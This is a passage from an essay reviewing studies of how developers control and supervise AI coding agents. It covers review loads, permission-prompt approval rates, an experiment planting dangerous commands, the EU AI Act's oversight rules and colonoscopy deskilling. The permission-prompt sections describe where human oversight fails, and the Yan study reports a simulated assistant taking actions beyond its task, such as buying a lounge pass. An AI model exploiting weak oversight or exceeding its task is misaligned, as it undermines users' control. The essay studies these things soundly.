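Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers use an agent for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, then interviewed them. They also analysed 99 survey responses.

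Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. They also gave the agent little to do at a time. The median developer assigned 1.8 steps per request, and two developers with plans of more than 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

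The developers checked the results by reading the changed lines, running tests, clicking through the program's screens or tracing faults with a debugger. Five tested more systematically when they used agents. One had the agent write tests for every change, although tests by the same agent aren't an independent check on its code.

The survey asked people which tasks they preferred to do with and without agents. These are some of the tasks they raised:

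| Task | Respondents who found agents suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans, such as a system's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and other specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
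| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Developers kept work mostly for practical reasons. Of the 99 respondents, 67 mentioned the quality of the software, especially whether it was correct and readable. Developers also had knowledge of their projects that the agent lacked, and some made a correction by hand because explaining it would have taken longer. One respondent reviewed everything independently because they were responsible for all the code they delivered. Others worried about having to maintain code that nobody on the team understood.

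These reasons, like the bookkeeper's for sorting her own invoices, can't be read as a control premium. The respondents also didn't seem to dislike delegating, since they rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6.

The researchers found their respondents by emailing 4,141 people who had been active around AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. This favours enthusiasts, so the enjoyment rating is a poor guide to developers in general. If anything, it makes the findings on control more convincing, because enthusiasts should be the most willing to let an agent run on its own, and none of the respondents described agents as suitable for that. The study can't show whether this control caught errors, because nobody counted the faults that the developers found or missed.

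### Familiar and unfamiliar code

How the 13 developers checked the agent's work depended on whether they knew the field. Nine did, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Of the four who didn't, three told the agent what they wanted and let it write the code, which they didn't necessarily read. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. Two of them refused to let it install extra packages, and the third used a debugger when the program didn't work properly. The fourth wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the project to him.

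It is reasonable for developers in an unfamiliar field to judge a program by how it behaves, because reading the code takes them longer and finds fewer faults. But watching a program reveals only the faults that show up in the cases they try. A login page may accept the right password and reject the wrong one while storing every password unencrypted. A developer might notice this by reading the code but won't by testing the page. Developers who rely on behaviour in unfamiliar work therefore have the least protection against hidden faults where they understand the code least.

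Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. The three who watched behaviour were working on a login system, a dashboard tutorial and an object-detection display, all of which produce something to look at. They might have checked a familiar display the same way, but three people are too few to tell.

### Who decides what in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, has much more data, but the evidence is less direct. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

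Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. If a developer asks for a way to reset forgotten passwords by email, with a link that expires after an hour, she has made the planning decisions. The agent then makes execution decisions, such as how to generate the link, where to store it and what to record in the log.

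Decisions left to the agent can be important too. The agent might make a serious mistake in execution, such as writing password reset links into a log that every employee can read. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer has real authority over the log only if she looks at it.

These percentages come from a language model that read the record of each session, listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It could make mistakes at every step. It had to judge which decisions were meaningful, and it may have counted a choice of database the same as a choice of file name. If Claude proposed a plan and the user typed "yes", either could have received the credit. The record also doesn't show whether a user read every changed line and had no objection, or settled the design with colleagues beforehand. Anthropic compared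 some of the labels with automatic logs, and one check found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some. That supports the labels for kinds of work, but no log records who made a decision. Anthropic also concedes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

The figures broadly agree with what Huang and colleagues saw, though Anthropic's users included managers, lawyers and scientists as well as developers. Anthropic's analysis left out automated runs with nobody steering, and including them would presumably lower the human share. It also didn't cover how often people approve individual actions, which Anthropic had examined in an earlier report.

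Experts got more work out of each instruction. An instruction from someone the model rated a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from the two groups doing different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

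Some of the remaining gap may come from how the model rated expertise. The model based its ratings on how precisely users framed their requests, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. A long, precise request gives an agent more to do before it has to ask a question, so it could raise both the rating and the output. Still, people who made more than 80% of the execution decisions got about eight actions per request, fewer than the average of ten, so these results don't suggest that expertise consists of closely controlling execution.

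### Do developers know how much time they save?

To decide what to delegate, a developer needs some idea of how much delegation helps. The best-known test of that idea dates from early 2025, when the tools were much weaker. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

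Becker and colleagues found that AI lengthened the developers' tasks by 19%. The developers had expected it to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The trial was an unusually hard test for AI, as Huang and colleagues point out, because the projects were large and the developers knew things about them that no tool had access to. METR (2025) itself worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools weren't useful in general. The gap between perceived and measured time has held up better than the slowdown. These experts had done the tasks themselves and still thought the tools had sped them up. If their aim was to save time, they over-relied on the tools whenever they chose to use them on tasks they would have finished sooner by hand.

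METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates of how AI changed the time per task:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Those who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

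METR calls the new data "very weak evidence" of the size of the gain, because the experiment had become hard to run. It required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more of them refused. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

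When developers keep tasks out of an experiment, the results can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her two of the ten hours, or 20%. If she withholds three of those four tasks, the experiment covers only seven tasks and measures a saving of half an hour, or 7%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026.

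That is likely, but the refusals alone wouldn't prove it, since developers in early 2025 were also convinced that AI was helping them. Self-reported gains have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because some of what people build quickly with AI, such as an unneeded dashboard, isn't worth building. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The lowest estimates came from METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial.

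### Twice as many changes at one company

Company records avoid both problems, because they show what people did and don't require anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

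The company got there in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to AI after allowing for company-wide changes, though other methods gave smaller estimates. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects, so most other companies should expect a smaller increase.

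Review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, these percentages imply roughly the following:

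| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing, but the number that no human looked at grew about ninefold. An approval without comments is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully or not at all.

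Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) didn't rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if the company had begun merging large amounts of code that broke the product, developers would have had to revert it.

However, a revert rate misses many faults. Developers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, and they can't revert a fault that nobody has noticed. Suppose that out of 1,000 changes, 20 break something within days and 30 contain a weakness that will matter next year. If developers revert the 20, the rate is 2%, and it would still be 2% if 60 changes had hidden weaknesses. Such weaknesses might also go unnoticed for longer when fewer people read the code.

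Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, or new ones from the AI's code, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. That test leaves out fixes by other developers and faults that take longer to appear.

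Data from other companies point to more review work and more bugs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review on AI programming, reports that the analytics firm Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found by May 2026 that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The literature review should be read with some caution because it misstates another result. It says METR's second trial left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, when the estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also found an increase in review work. In its survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

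### What developers say about trust

Most developers say their trust has conditions. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered a question about trust in AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
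| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, adds up the four kinds of trust to 87% and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is doubtful because the 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI, which 46% of respondents distrusted (Tech Brew, 2025). Someone who trusts output only after checking it could have been counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing their mind. Our World in Data notes that the respondents aren't a random sample either, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

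In a smaller poll in April 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. The tasks developers delegate fit the pattern in Huang's study. Among developers who build software with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, run or repair live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

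Trusting what one can easily verify is close to calibrated reliance, provided that people do verify it. The records from He's company suggest that people verify less under pressure. Its developers may well have held the same view as the 48%, but each had twice as many pull requests to review, and nearly a third of all changes went in without human review.

### When last year's caution is out of date

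The developers in Huang's study mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models followed within months, and Huang and colleagues accept that newer tools may suit more tasks and need less line-by-line review. One respondent had already noticed that jobs they used to break into small pieces now worked in larger pieces. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, although a change in what people used the tool for may explain part of the drop.

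A sensible habit of checking can therefore become under-reliance when the agent improves. Suppose that reading a change takes 20 minutes and finds any fault, and that a missed fault wastes five hours. Reading saves time overall if more than one change in 15 has a fault. If the agent gets 15% of changes wrong, 20 minutes of reading saves an average of 45 minutes. If a new model gets only 3% wrong, reading saves an average of nine minutes, so a developer who still reads everything loses 11 minutes per change. She may also keep writing code by hand that the agent would now get right.

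Caution about using agents on old code has held up better than some other kinds of caution. After adopting AI, developers at He's company produced about 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents in Huang's study had warned against using agents on old code, and METR's first trial took place in mature projects. The pull-request estimates average over many months, though, so the latest agents may already do better on old code than those figures suggest.

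The strongest reply is that the 3% includes only faults that have already come to light. Code that is hard to maintain causes no trouble until someone needs to change it, and a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Suppose another 2% of changes contain a fault of this kind, each taking 40 hours to deal with once it surfaces, and that a careful reader would catch half of them. Catching those would save another 24 minutes per change on average, enough to make reading everything worthwhile again. The developer couldn't have learned this from her records, because they don't yet include the late faults.

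Researchers still disagree about how common such faults are. An earlier study by He and several colleagues found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor gained speed in the short term but became more complex in the long term. But Borg and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI, and found that it was no harder to maintain. Both studies involve older tools than today's. The company records in He's later study don't cover security faults, so they can't show whether the thinner review let more of them through.

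A developer can't wait years to find out, but she could read a random tenth of the agent's changes as closely as she once read all of them. This would reveal the faults a careful reader can see, including those that haven't yet caused trouble, as long as she still knows the code well enough to judge it. But at 44 pull requests a month, she would read only about four and need nearly two years to reach 100. She would have changed models several times by then. A team of 20 that pooled its results would reach 100 in five weeks.

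## Approving an agent's actions one by one

A developer who reads an agent's code before merging it may be too late to prevent some harm. While working, the agent may delete a file, install a package or send data to another service, and these actions can leave no trace in the finished code. Many agents therefore stop before such an action and show a permission prompt, which displays the action, often as a line of code, so that the user can allow or refuse it.

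Requiring a person's approval made sense as the default safeguard. The agent picks its commands as it works, so nobody can list them all beforehand. The user knows what she asked for and which files she needs to keep, and if she refuses a harmful command, it never runs. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action.

Approving an agent's actions one by one protects users only if they read the permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about these requests. Of these practitioners, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

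### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts without reviewing them.

The approval rate alone can't show this, because most prompts concern harmless actions, such as running a project's tests, which users are right to approve. If ten of 1,000 prompts concern harmful actions, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 990, or 99%. A user who approves 970 may have refused all ten harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless ones and approved all ten harmful ones.

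The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over just one of them. If a plan had 16 steps and she objected to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, she would reject 39% of plans without checking them any more carefully than single prompts. A user may also reject a plan only to ask for changes.

Still, other evidence suggests that developers care more about an agent's direction than about its individual commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command. This fits the way developers keep most planning decisions and leave most execution decisions to the agent.

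A yes-or-no prompt is also a clumsy way to redirect an agent. If a developer refuses to let the agent install a package, her refusal may not show whether she objects to that package or to adding any package. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw, and many actions never reach a person for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

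### One dangerous command in each session

To measure over-reliance, researchers need a prompt that the user clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it could do no harm, because only the text had changed.

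Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only the testers or only the check stopped, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

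| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review every command that the check let through would have added little. If they had behaved as they did in the experiment, the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check stopped but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because some of those looked less dangerous to the testers too. People who saw fewer prompts might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

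Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop. But Anthropic didn't report how the study determined when each tester saw the dangerous prompt, so part of the drop could also be because testers with long sessions were less careful to begin with. Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

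These figures may not apply to developers at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, where they had no project of their own to lose. Of Salerno's respondents, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so developers might refuse more often in their own projects. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in real work than the study's one per session, which could make developers less watchful.

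The experiment also tested only one kind of error. It didn't cover actions that are safe but not what the user wanted, which she may be better able to recognise than an automated check. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. That number matters because a check could stop every dangerous command by blocking all commands, which would make it useless.

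Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

Its data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and someone working on a live database has more reason to approve each step by hand, so the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start.

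### When people do refuse

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

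Several differences could explain why Yan's participants refused actions so much more often than the testers did. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants reviewed went beyond the task, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

Developers often get little help from approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt may show only a program's name, even though approving it allows everything inside that program to run.

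A refusal rate is also harder to interpret when the right answer is partly a matter of preference. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the participants who had to approve or refuse each action allowed an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Someone who approves the call may welcome it, so counting every approval as over-reliance would exaggerate the problem.

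Reducing the number of prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had approved the other eight actions, all of which the task required. This group still saw all seven actions that went beyond the task and refused 53.9% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the participant's approval, and participants chose approval in 114 of 140 rules. When asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8%. Overall, their rules and refusals stopped only 39.6% of such actions.

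Yan recruited part of the third group later, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random, and 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in. Participants in all three groups had formal authority over most of what the assistant did. They all reported a strong sense of control, even the group that stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

### Approval and interruption with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

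Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users, on this reading, have learned where their attention is most useful, so they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Habit could explain the rise in automatic approval equally well, and the rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approved each action partly because of the default settings. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace those refusals.

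Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening, though they have no reason to intervene when a turn is going well.

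The interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate. Anthropic didn't compare the interruptions with the agent's errors, so the rate doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments or roughly at random.

Interrupting also works only if the user can still prevent or undo the damage. In separate data from software that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent harm from these actions when a later interruption can't. For the rest, watching the agent and reversing its mistakes may be enough, if someone notices them.

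Surveys lend some support to both readings. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, which suggests they direct their attention well. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

The results from Wu and colleagues are more consistent with habit. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, close to the 67% among other developers. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. The survey compared developers by how much freedom they gave agents rather than by experience, so it doesn't directly test Anthropic's interpretation.

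The case that people approve requests out of habit is stronger for individual prompts. People say they check risky requests more carefully, but most testers approved a clearly dangerous one, and observed behavior is better evidence than self-reports. These studies don't rule out that experienced users supervise a whole session better than beginners, because none measured how many errors each group caught.

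### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of certain products. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files, so the requirement wouldn't cover the agents used by most of the developers in these studies.

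The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, termed automation bias in the law. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

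These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a related duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

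There is little evidence that awareness alone helps much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, some developers knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, and knowing about incidents differs from knowing about one's own automation bias. Skitka's training reduced one kind of error but had no effect on the other.

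Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the law puts the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Only the provider has this duty, although the bias has organisational causes as well as technical ones. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but it could do so and still give them far more decisions than they can check.

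The power to refuse doesn't make oversight effective either. Anthropic's testers could refuse every prompt, yet most approved the dangerous one. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports the argument for clearly dangerous commands. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require people to approve every action.

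The studies do support the broader requirement that oversight be effective, and they suggest how a regulator could test it. An organisation could plant known errors in a system's output, then count how many its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision was. Planting errors would partly answer this, because the organisation would know which outputs it had made wrong. The method would work for a forged document in an asylum file, but not for judging whether an applicant's story is believable, because even careful officials may disagree about that.

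## Whether people who delegate can still do and judge the work

Overseers who no longer know the work well enough to recognise a mistake will catch few real errors, even if their organisation plants errors in the system's output. Some checks need little knowledge. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, and anyone can look up whether a court case exists. But checkers must understand the work to tell whether a real case supports an argument, or why a program fails when two people use it at once.

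This gives professionals a practical reason to keep doing some of the work themselves, though few mention it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use generative AI at work why they had thought critically about a task. Of these, 116 mentioned avoiding a bad outcome, and only 13 mentioned developing their own skills. The second reason holds only if handing over work weakens people's understanding of it.

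### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspicious growths on the screen. It ran on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after:

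| Examinations | Number | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate in unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to depend on the markings and searched less carefully without them. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues makes this plausible, because it found that doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking it.

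But the study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work may have tired doctors or left them with less time. He also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

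The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop in adenoma detection after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, such as the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results with AI on are also consistent with another cause. Budzyń and colleagues report that a randomised trial found this software raises detection by about 20%. If the doctors were as skilled as before but their new patients had fewer adenomas, an unassisted rate of 22.4% would correspond to about 27% with AI, close to the 25.3% they achieved. If the patients were the same and the doctors did worse only when the AI was off, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. So either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less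 careful even with the AI on. Data from clinics that had no AI that winter would have helped distinguish these explanations.

If the AI did cause the drop, some trials have probably exaggerated its benefits. When doctors alternate between working with and without AI, the AI could look better partly because using it has made their unassisted examinations worse. In the second period, AI seemed to add 2.9 points to the detection rate. But doctors using AI still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance.

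### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may have shifted their attention rather than lost ability. When software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compared this shift to using calculators and autopilots, and said it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong.

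They also wrote that the Polish results show this shift already happening, but the study did not record where the doctors directed their attention. If the doctors had used the freed attention well, one would expect better results with AI than before it arrived. The detection rate shows no such improvement, though it wouldn't capture better decisions about which growths to treat. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

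A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
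|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse between the first and last periods.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the first and last periods were an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. The measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, and any loss in Poland may have been mainly in small growths, since the doctors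 there found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be true. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors search less carefully only while they are used to the AI's markings, the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That would be a change of habit rather than a lost skill, but it could still harm patients in a clinic where the AI is available only on some days.

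A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors who used AI kept up their detection rates when they worked without it. The doctors who already found the most adenomas continued to improve. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues conclude more cautiously that studies of deskilling differ too much in their periods, patients and methods to settle the question.

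### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The doctors already had the skill, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a new one when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the group as mostly junior.

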